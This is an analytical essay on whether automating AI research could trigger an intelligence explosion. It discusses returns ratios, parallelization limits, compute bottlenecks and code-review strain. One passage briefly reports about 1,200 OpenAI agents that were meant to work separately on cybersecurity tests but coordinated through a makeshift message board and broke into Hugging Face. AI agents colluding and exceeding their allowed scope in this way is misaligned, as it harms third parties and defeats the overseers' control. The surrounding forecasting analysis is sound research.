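The paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Here the output is growth in chip density and the input is the number of researchers. The same doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a report on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year.

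Chips improved enormously over the same period despite this fall in research productivity. At 6.8% a year, an 18-fold fall takes about 43 years, in which chip density doubles 21 times. The number of researchers doubled only about four times, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. In the standard equation for idea production, this gives a beta of about 0.2 if lambda is 1. On the same assumption, the estimate of beta for the whole economy is 3.1, so a doubling of research effort goes with only a third of a doubling in technology.

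Some of this difference comes from the choice of units. If we measured chips by the square root of their density, every growth rate would halve and beta would double. We can therefore infer little about one field from another field's beta unless both measure progress in comparable units. For AI, a useful unit is the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run.

### Why lambda is hard to measure

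When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_R, the standard equation implies that

$$\beta\, g_A = \lambda\, g_R$$

Historical data give the two growth rates, and therefore the ratio of lambda to beta, but not lambda or beta separately. A sudden doubling of researchers would help to separate them, because growth would double at once if lambda were 1 but rise by only 68% if lambda were 0.75. But most fields grow gradually, and a sudden change in staff usually comes with changes in funding and equipment.

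The lambda of 0.7 that often appears in discussions of AI is an assumption. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used it as a penalty for working in parallel in a model of how quickly AI might take off. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, borrowed it from Davidson for his own estimate, so the two uses are not independent evidence for the figure. It is close to the 0.75 that economists sometimes assume.

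The exact value of lambda matters for career choices, because an extra researcher adds 70% as much as the average one if lambda is 0.7, but only 40% as much if it is 0.4.

### The returns ratio

Forecasters can avoid separating lambda from beta if they only want to know whether AI progress will speed up or slow down after automation. They use the returns ratio, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With steady growth,

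$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of them that the same chips can run. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling. With a lambda of 0.7, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before if r is 1.4, and 13% more if r is 0.8. If lambda were 0.35 and r were still 1.4, each doubling would take only 7% less time than the one before.

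Researchers associated with Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have made several of the estimates. The output is usually how little computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and the input is the number of researchers or a broader measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models and computer vision, among other fields. Ege Erdil and two colleagues had earlier studied chess software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, compared how fast efficiency doubles in several fields with the growth of research inputs. Tadepalli collected these results along with one from Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

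| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind their own figures are weak and the models misspecified, and that experiments would be the best way to learn more.

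Forecasting from historical data also takes a lot of judgment. In a discussion with Greenblatt, Davidson started from an r of about 1.4 for computer vision. He doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after initial training. He lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and then considered further reductions. Each upward adjustment is larger than a change in r from 1.2 to 1.

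The choice of input matters just as much. Tadepalli uses an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5 times a year. Dividing this by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 on the same scale, gives an r of 1.07. If experimental computing power also counts as an input, the input grows at about 1.15 and r falls to 0.8. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 on the logarithmic scale, which would give an r of 4.4. An r of 4.4 would make sense if ideas spread freely between companies, while 1.07 would make sense if each laboratory mostly relied on its own people.

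### Tadepalli's two conditions

The standard equation treats research labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the same assumption, enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a much better one.

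His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating while computing hardware and human staff stay fixed.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back. When AI can do a share α of the tasks, total research effort cannot exceed

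$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where L is the number of human researchers and sigma (σ) is how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. With his baseline sigma of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows up to 5.9 times the research effort of the people alone, and automating 90% allows up to about 370 times. If no task can make up for another (a sigma of 0), the limits are only 2 and 10 times.

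If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, it can work on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the automated workforce doesn't grow. Efficiency gains act like population growth because they let the same chips run more automated researchers.

Each condition has its own returns ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1. The efficiency ratio is the number of times the automated workforce doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The capability ratio is the number of times the human bottleneck limit in the formula doubles for the same increase in effort. Tadepalli's baseline value for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The baseline value for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

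The efficiency figure combines four measurements. Dividing each by his growth rate for research staff shows how much they disagree:

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
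| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language model gains that don't depend on the size of the training run, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The first row is closest to the input the model needs, because running costs determine how many automated researchers a company can afford. But it covers only a few AI models over a short period. The other three rows cover training, which is less relevant.

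The last row casts the most doubt on forecasts of an explosion. It comes from an analysis that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency, and all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on larger training runs. If training runs stopped growing, similar gains might stop too. Dropping this row and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the estimated efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

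It isn't clear that we should read the last row so pessimistically. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size while their companies were rapidly buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be why researchers found so few. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look, though nobody knows how much they would find.

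### How Tadepalli measures capability

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the automated share indirectly. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Since 2023 this horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to computing power.

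He then estimates how research time is spread across short and long tasks. In his baseline, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This estimate comes from METR's tasks longer than four hours, of which only 15 have measured completion times. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the share automated per doubling to about 30%, which reduces the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting sigma to 0 has a similar effect. Making both changes reduces the returns to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion.

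To combine these uncertainties, he drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, capability returns did in 85%, and both did in 49%. He doesn't treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose from weak and mostly historical data.

His firmer conclusion is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck. It had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. In this model, work that makes AI cheaper to run may therefore contribute more to an explosion than work that lets it do new tasks.

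The model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers, but not the computing power for training new models or running experiments. This omission could make an explosion look too likely. In the model, AI also never takes over every research task, and better-than-human judgment about what to study counts only as an efficiency gain. These two simplifications could make an explosion look too unlikely.

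### Whether labor can replace computing power

Computing power for experiments may be the most important omission for human researchers too. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, adding researchers may only lengthen the queue for chips, but they remain useful if careful thought can replace some experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine how well computing power can substitute for labor from the spending patterns of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured labor by headcount, and used wages and chip rental prices as the costs of labor and computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to labor over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per person, the two are probably good substitutes.

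Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, labor can largely make up for scarce computing power, and below 1, computing power eventually becomes a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 in their first model, which treats all research computing power alike. In their second model, the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest AI models. Those experiments needed more computing power as AI models grew, and the estimate was −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero, where extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

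They preferred the second model and concluded that computing power could be a major bottleneck, but changed their minds only a little. They had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a fixed multiple of training computing power at every company. That assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledged that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also included staff who do no research. Readers also objected that companies may hire slowly because they can't train and manage newcomers fast enough, whatever the price of chips.

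These estimates matter far more for a flood of AI labor than for one extra person. In 2024, according to The Information, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing power. If it divided its budget efficiently, labor's 41% share of this spending is also labor's share of the effect on research effort. So 1% more labor raises research effort by about 0.4%, however easily the two inputs replace each other. Much larger increases give very different results, ignoring duplication:

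| Increase in research labor, with computing power fixed | Poor substitutes (elasticity 0.5) | In between (elasticity 1) | Good substitutes (elasticity 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% more research effort | 0.4% more | 0.4% more |
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.7 times | 17 times | 241 times |

Someone who thinks limited computing power will stop an intelligence explosion can still think that another researcher is useful today. The limit makes an extra researcher less valuable, but with a lambda of 0.7 and a labor share of 41%, a 1% increase in staff still raises yearly progress by about 0.29%.

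Greenblatt reached a higher labor share, about 60%. Partly from informal polling, he guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times as slowly, which implies that figure. A reader combined his guesses with software efficiency growing 3.5 times a year and got a returns ratio of 1.5 if all inputs grow, but 0.9 if computing power stays fixed. The second figure rises to 0.99 if efficiency grows 4 times a year. Greenblatt accepted the correction to his arithmetic, but he now thinks that doubling training efficiency may quadruple the value of AI labor. That would double these ratios and make an explosion look likely again, without any new data about computing power.

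### Feedback from the rest of the economy

AI can also improve chips, and AI companies can spend their revenue on more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that make one another more productive, and an economy that reinvests its higher output in research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, where output grows without limit in finite time.

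If doubling research effort still produced about five doublings of chip density, as it has in the past, automating some chip research could make up for poor returns in software. But new chips take years to design and manufacture, so this feedback would be much slower than updating software.

The simulation's results also depend on whether human tasks become a bottleneck. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a threshold of 13% of tasks for fully explosive growth, but explains that this low figure assumes human tasks never limit progress in this way. With bottlenecks, adding AI workers would have less and less effect unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly. Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation can overcome the bottlenecks, but whether automation will be that fast remains an open question.

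### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI systems already improve research enough to sustain an acceleration on their own. They multiply three quantities: the returns ratio, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. The acceleration can sustain itself only if the product exceeds 1.

They take the returns ratio to be about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On their scale, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 6.5%, so each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

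For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that an AI model made them about four times as productive. Index scores had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with software engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

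Their threshold depends on the returns ratio, however. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, each point would need to add only 8% to research productivity, so the 9% figure would be enough. If AI had made researchers only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, and r would have to be about 3.5 for that to be enough. The conclusion is reasonable, but if the staff's reports were accurate, the uncertainty in r alone could overturn it.

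Even a real acceleration could be temporary, because AI might improve only some parts of the training process. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's use by a factor of ten, the total falls by a factor of 1.8. Cutting that process's use to zero would only raise the factor to 2. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

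### What one more capabilities researcher adds today

Whether r is above or below 1 has little effect on how much sooner AGI arrives because of one person's work. If the pace of research depends only on how advanced AI already is, a small head start stays the same length until AGI. Similarly, a hiker who sets out 15 minutes early arrives 15 minutes early, whether the path gets steeper or turns downhill.

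What reduces the head start is growth that would have happened anyway, such as new staff and chips paid for by outside investors. If AI multiplies what people and chips achieve, an extra person-year of capabilities work brings AGI forward by approximately

$$\frac{\lambda s}{N\,G^{\lambda}} \text{ years}$$

where N is the number of researchers, s is labor's share of the effect on research effort, and G is how many times larger the outside supply of people and chips will be when AGI arrives. The returns ratio doesn't appear. For a field of 10,000 people, the formula gives:

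| Assumptions | No outside growth | Outside growth of 50% a year for eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda 1, only labor matters | 53 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Lambda 0.7, only labor matters | 37 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Lambda 0.7, labor share 41% | 15 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Lambda 0.4, labor share 41% | 9 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The true figure is probably between the two columns. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, much faster than in the second column. But some of that growth happens because AI progress attracts investment. That part isn't outside growth, so less of the head start disappears.

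These estimates support the view that an ordinary capabilities researcher only slightly reduces the time available for alignment work, but the support is weaker when AI supplies its own growth. With a lambda of 0.7, a labor share of 41% and no outside growth, a thousand extra people working for one year would bring AGI forward by about 10 days. The formula also omits the rare discoveries that make everyone else more productive or attract investors.

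An r above 1 would still matter a great deal to alignment researchers, because it could leave them much less time between the first automated researchers and far more capable systems. In this model, though, the extra person mostly moves that whole period earlier without shortening it.

Companies could replace much of this guesswork simply by asking their research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. The answer for researchers alone would show how much extra people add now, and the answer for both would give lambda without needing to know beta. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that at Anthropic, doubling researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast and doubling chips 1.18 times. Together, those guesses imply a lambda of about 0.8.

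## How many researchers can usefully work at the same time

If a laboratory measured lambda by doubling its present staff, the result could be far too high for a much larger workforce. AI could create such a workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched human experts at research and cost about as much to run as they do today, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. With a constant lambda of 0.7, going from 4,000 researchers to 4 million would make progress 126 times as fast if nothing else held it back. If no more than 40,000 could usefully work at once, progress would be five times as fast.

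### A ceiling on useful research effort

In the standard equation for idea production, a field can reach any rate of progress by adding enough researchers. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks every field has a limit at any given time, which depends on its parallelization technology. By this he means the tools and methods for dividing research, doing the parts at the same time and combining the results. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

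$$E = \min(R, P)$$

R is the research effort available, and P is the most effort that current parallelization technology can put to use. For example, software that coordinates a team of AI agents raises P, because it lets a single project make good use of more computing power.

Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that fields ran short of researchers before they ran short of useful work for them. If he is right, another capabilities researcher still speeds up the field today. But we can then learn little about the ceiling from historical data, because fields have rarely reached it.

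Automation could change this by making R grow much faster. Trammell describes three possible results:

1. P grows at least as fast as research effort. The ceiling never binds, and the standard forecast holds.
2. P grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. AI progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so.
3. P grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

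The standard equation can put rough numbers on this if E replaces R. Suppose lambda is 0.7, the returns ratio r is 1.4, and the number of automated researchers doubles whenever software efficiency does. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last only if effective effort has risen by 64% in the meantime. If the ceiling already binds, the result depends on how fast it rises:

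| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software efficiency | Time the next doubling takes, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | 13% less |
| 80% | 6% less |
| 64% | The same |
| 40% | 12% more |
| No rise | 41% more |

If r is below 1, AI software can't set off an explosion on fixed hardware, with or without a ceiling. Most of the central estimates suggest that r is above 1, but the outcome then still depends on how fast P grows, which Trammell says hardly anyone has studied.

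### Serial experiments and coordination

Part of the limit comes from computations within each experiment that must run in sequence. A laboratory can't avoid these steps by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters has so many possible settings that storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

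*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples of computations that are serial by nature, such as simulating a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose next state depends on its present one. Nobody has shown that AI research as a whole is serial in this way, but training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers can shorten the wait by training more efficiently, or by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress.

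Experience can also take time to acquire. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued that even a superintelligent system might begin most jobs at entry level. Copies of the system could pool what they learn, but adding more copies wouldn't let them learn from events that haven't happened yet. This limit applies more to running a company than to improving training code, where an AI system can quickly see the result of a change.

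The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million automated researchers have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and fit their work together. They have some advantages over people, since new copies can start with everything the old ones know and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the limit when AI systems take over research from people.

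However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If ten teams choose at random among ten research directions, they cover 6.5 of them on average, but ten copies that all prefer the same direction cover only one unless something makes them spread out. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

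AI agents can already coordinate in large numbers. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But this wasn't an experiment on team size, so we can't tell how much less a hundred agents would have achieved.

### How long each round of improvement takes

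A laboratory has to finish an improvement before building on it, however many researchers it can put to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time this takes the generation time. It can be seconds for an AI system that rewrites the software around a model, months for better methods of initial training, and decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so the paper predicts that they will soon run out of gains unless the slower parts improve too.

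The paper discusses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, computers would be infinitely fast.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to make and install the chips. After four years, computers would be 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. Their speed would then multiply by 16 every year, which is extremely fast but constant growth.

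More generally, a quantity A that improves in separate steps can become infinite in finite time only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

where T is the length of each cycle and ΔA is the gain it produces. The first condition means that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, so the cycles must shrink toward zero quickly enough. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year shrink too slowly, because their total has no limit. Larger gains per cycle can't make up for this. The second condition requires only that the gains add up without limit, and even a fixed gain per cycle will do that.

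Hardly anyone expects AI to become infinitely capable, so the practical question is how short research cycles can get. Suppose a cycle takes three months and improves AI software by 20%, which makes the software 2.1 times as good each year. If extra researchers raise the gain per cycle to 50%, the software becomes 5.1 times as good each year. Once the laboratory has as many researchers as it can use, adding more won't raise the gain, but shorter cycles still help. Halving the cycle length while keeping the 20% gain makes the software 4.3 times as good each year.

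The author thinks progress might accelerate as AI systems shorten the cycles, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally level off. Even the steady phase might not be safe, because research at ten times its present speed would bring a decade of progress every year. The author suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. This would help outsiders judge how fast progress could become, which they can't do from staff numbers alone.

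### The slow corporations thought experiment

Automated researchers may both outnumber human researchers and think much faster. To estimate the combined effect, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies, each with a total of 10 million H100-years of computing power. An H100-year is one Nvidia H100 AI chip running for a year.

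| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | The usual mix at a leading AI company that has grown fast | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year at a company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. The year lasts 50 subjective years for them, so AutomatedCorp has fewer chips in order to spread the same total computing power over that time. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore the other effects of the longer timespan, such as the chance to train a model for five years.

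They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. If making researchers slower, fewer and less able would slow progress this much, they argue, making them faster, more numerous and better should speed it up by at least a similar factor. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times. By the same reasoning, someone who expects SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little speedup from automation.

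The argument depends much more on speed than on the number of researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland give SlowCorp a fifth as many people as NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 50 times as many, but they allow for heavy duplication of work. With a lambda of 0.7 for the smaller company and 0.3 for the larger, each change in headcount makes a difference of only about a factor of three, while the change in thinking time makes a difference of a factor of 50. Most of the argument would therefore hold even if few researchers could usefully work at the same time. Long experiments would weaken it more, because fast thinkers still have to wait for the results.

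Multiplying 50 by three gives 150, before counting the researchers' greater ability. Anyone who guesses 20 is therefore already assuming that limited computing power cancels most of the gain.

### Why the speedup might be smaller

Scarce labor may slow research more than abundant labor speeds it up. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but adding far more water hardly helps. Their argument assumes this effect is small. To see how much it could matter, suppose labor has a 41% share of the effect on research effort, computing power stays fixed, and there is no duplication:

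| How well labor replaces computing power | Research with a tenth of the labor | Research with ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 1 | 2.6 times slower | 2.6 times faster |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 4.7 times slower | 1.6 times faster |

With an elasticity of 0.5, SlowCorp being hopeless would not imply that AutomatedCorp would achieve much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt the effect is this strong, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold over about 12 years without making either input useless.

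A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that this growth had been gradual, so the industry had time to adapt. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and an ordinary initial training run wouldn't finish in its week. Much of its trouble comes from using research methods that other companies developed for a different balance of people and chips. The commenter thought the right comparison was with a company from a world that had always had SlowCorp's limits, but they had no idea how fast AI would progress there. This seems to me a valid objection to the tenfold guess, since a company that had adapted might do much better than SlowCorp.

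Automation might still achieve a lot. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose AI researchers are all of median ability. To them, a human laboratory would look much like AutomatedCorp looks to us. The claim that extra speed stops being useful just above human speed therefore needs evidence about AI research itself.

Another commenter thought the real constraint was the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which is also the input in Whitfill and Wu's second model. The commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to RLHF or reasoning models. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, which would leave enough compute for many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress,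 which he thought was acceptable. The commenter agreed that this might work.

A third critic accepted most of the argument but expected a speedup of 10 times instead of 20, because a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Someone replied that even with a lambda of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would make research about five times as fast, and the AI researchers would still think 50 times as fast. Another reader noticed that people mostly disagreed because they had different ideas of how discoveries depend on one another. If discoveries form a few long chains, extra workers can do little, but if many routes lead to the same result, extra workers can get around a slow step.

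### Code output and human review

Software engineering offers some evidence of what happens when AI greatly increases output at one stage of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for approval, and merging it adds them to the product.

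The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to allow for trends that affected everyone. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, kept rising with use, and had doubled after about nine months. The company approached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

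The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers didn't have to undo or repair merged changes more often. Perhaps the company could safely reduce human review, or perhaps these measures miss problems that take longer to appear. Developers also chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the study can't establish the exact size of AI's effect.

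Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output further, from writing code to releasing software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The gains were much smaller at later stages:

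| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three generations of AI tools, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, which means extra code can do little to replace human effort at the next stage. If the two had equal weight at some stage, unlimited AI output with the same human effort would raise that stage's output by only 26%. The number of new apps in app stores also rose, but people's total use of new apps did not. The new apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

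Code from AI developers shows a similar strain on reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and larger organizations with AI projects. In a typical quarter, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Over time, reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories, though people may have read some of them without commenting.

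AI reviewers could relieve this bottleneck, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using them had removed the difficulty of reviewing so much code. That result is hard to interpret because the people with the most code to review may also have the most reason to use AI reviewers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* suggests a more lasting limit. It treats the parts of a task that require new human judgments as the serial fraction in Amdahl's law, so they limit the speedup even if AI does everything else.

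### Why these studies don't measure lambda

To measure lambda, researchers would have to compare the progress of two groups that differ in size but have equally able members, the same tools and the same starting point. The software studies show what happens when roughly the same people get better tools. They also count code and releases, which are poor measures of discovery because the amount of code doesn't reliably reflect the number or importance of the new ideas in it.

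A lambda calculated from these results can easily be misleading. If we treat 2.8 times as many commits as 2.8 times as many researchers, and 1.3 times as many releases as 1.3 times the progress, lambda is about 0.25. If we use lines of code instead of commits, it is 0.09. We can't use either figure to predict what would happen if a company also hired more reviewers.

Anthropic's figures on its own research don't settle how many researchers can usefully work at the same time either. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of this work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. But that share could rise whether the company made the same amount of progress as before or twice as much.

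### Testing larger teams of agents

Researchers can double the number of AI agents in an experiment and then return to the starting point, which human laboratories can't easily do with their staff. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model.

Suppose ten agents reduce the training time by 5% in a day, and twenty agents with the same starting code reduce it by 8%. The larger team has made about 1.6 times as much progress, which corresponds to a lambda of 0.7. If doubling the team to 40 agents and again to 80 gave the same ratio each time, the power law would fit, but if the ratio fell toward 1, the teams would be approaching a ceiling on their progress. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much the software raised that ceiling.

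The experiment would have to separate duplication from rising difficulty. A larger team uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a long test would make lambda look too low. The researchers would also need to decide whether each new agent gets its own computing power for experiments or shares a fixed amount. If agents share, the experiment would measure the returns to labor alone, which are lower if agents have to wait for chips.

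Kim and Liu's comparison of agent configurations comes fairly close to this, but they chose the tasks in advance, whereas a research team also has to decide what to try next. NanoGPT would better test the ability to make those decisions, but it is so small that agents would wait far less time for training runs than researchers at a leading laboratory do.

Trammell also suggests studying the improvements already made to NanoGPT. If most of them work equally well alone or together, different people could have found them at the same time. If many work only after earlier changes, people probably had to find them in sequence, and a larger team would have saved less time.

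## Whether alignment research is harder to share out than capabilities research

Soares's case against capabilities work assumes that extra people speed up capabilities research more than they do the decisive part of alignment. Nobody has measured whether this is true. Trammell's proposed test of team size could measure it if researchers ran the test on one capabilities problem and one alignment problem, with the same agents and computing power per agent. If lambda were 0.7 for the capabilities problem and 0.3 for the alignment problem, quadrupling the number of people in both fields would make capabilities research 2.6 times as fast and alignment research only 1.5 times as fast. A low lambda in both fields wouldn't support Soares's argument, which depends on the difference between the two values.

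Evidence from human research is harder to interpret. It would suggest that alignment work is serial if most of the important results came from people who had spent years on one idea, and that the work can be shared out if they came from newcomers who solved pieces that others had defined. Slow progress alone is consistent with both. McAleese counted only eight people working on agent foundations, so that area could be slow because the theory is serial or because so few people work on it.

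### How different kinds of alignment work divide

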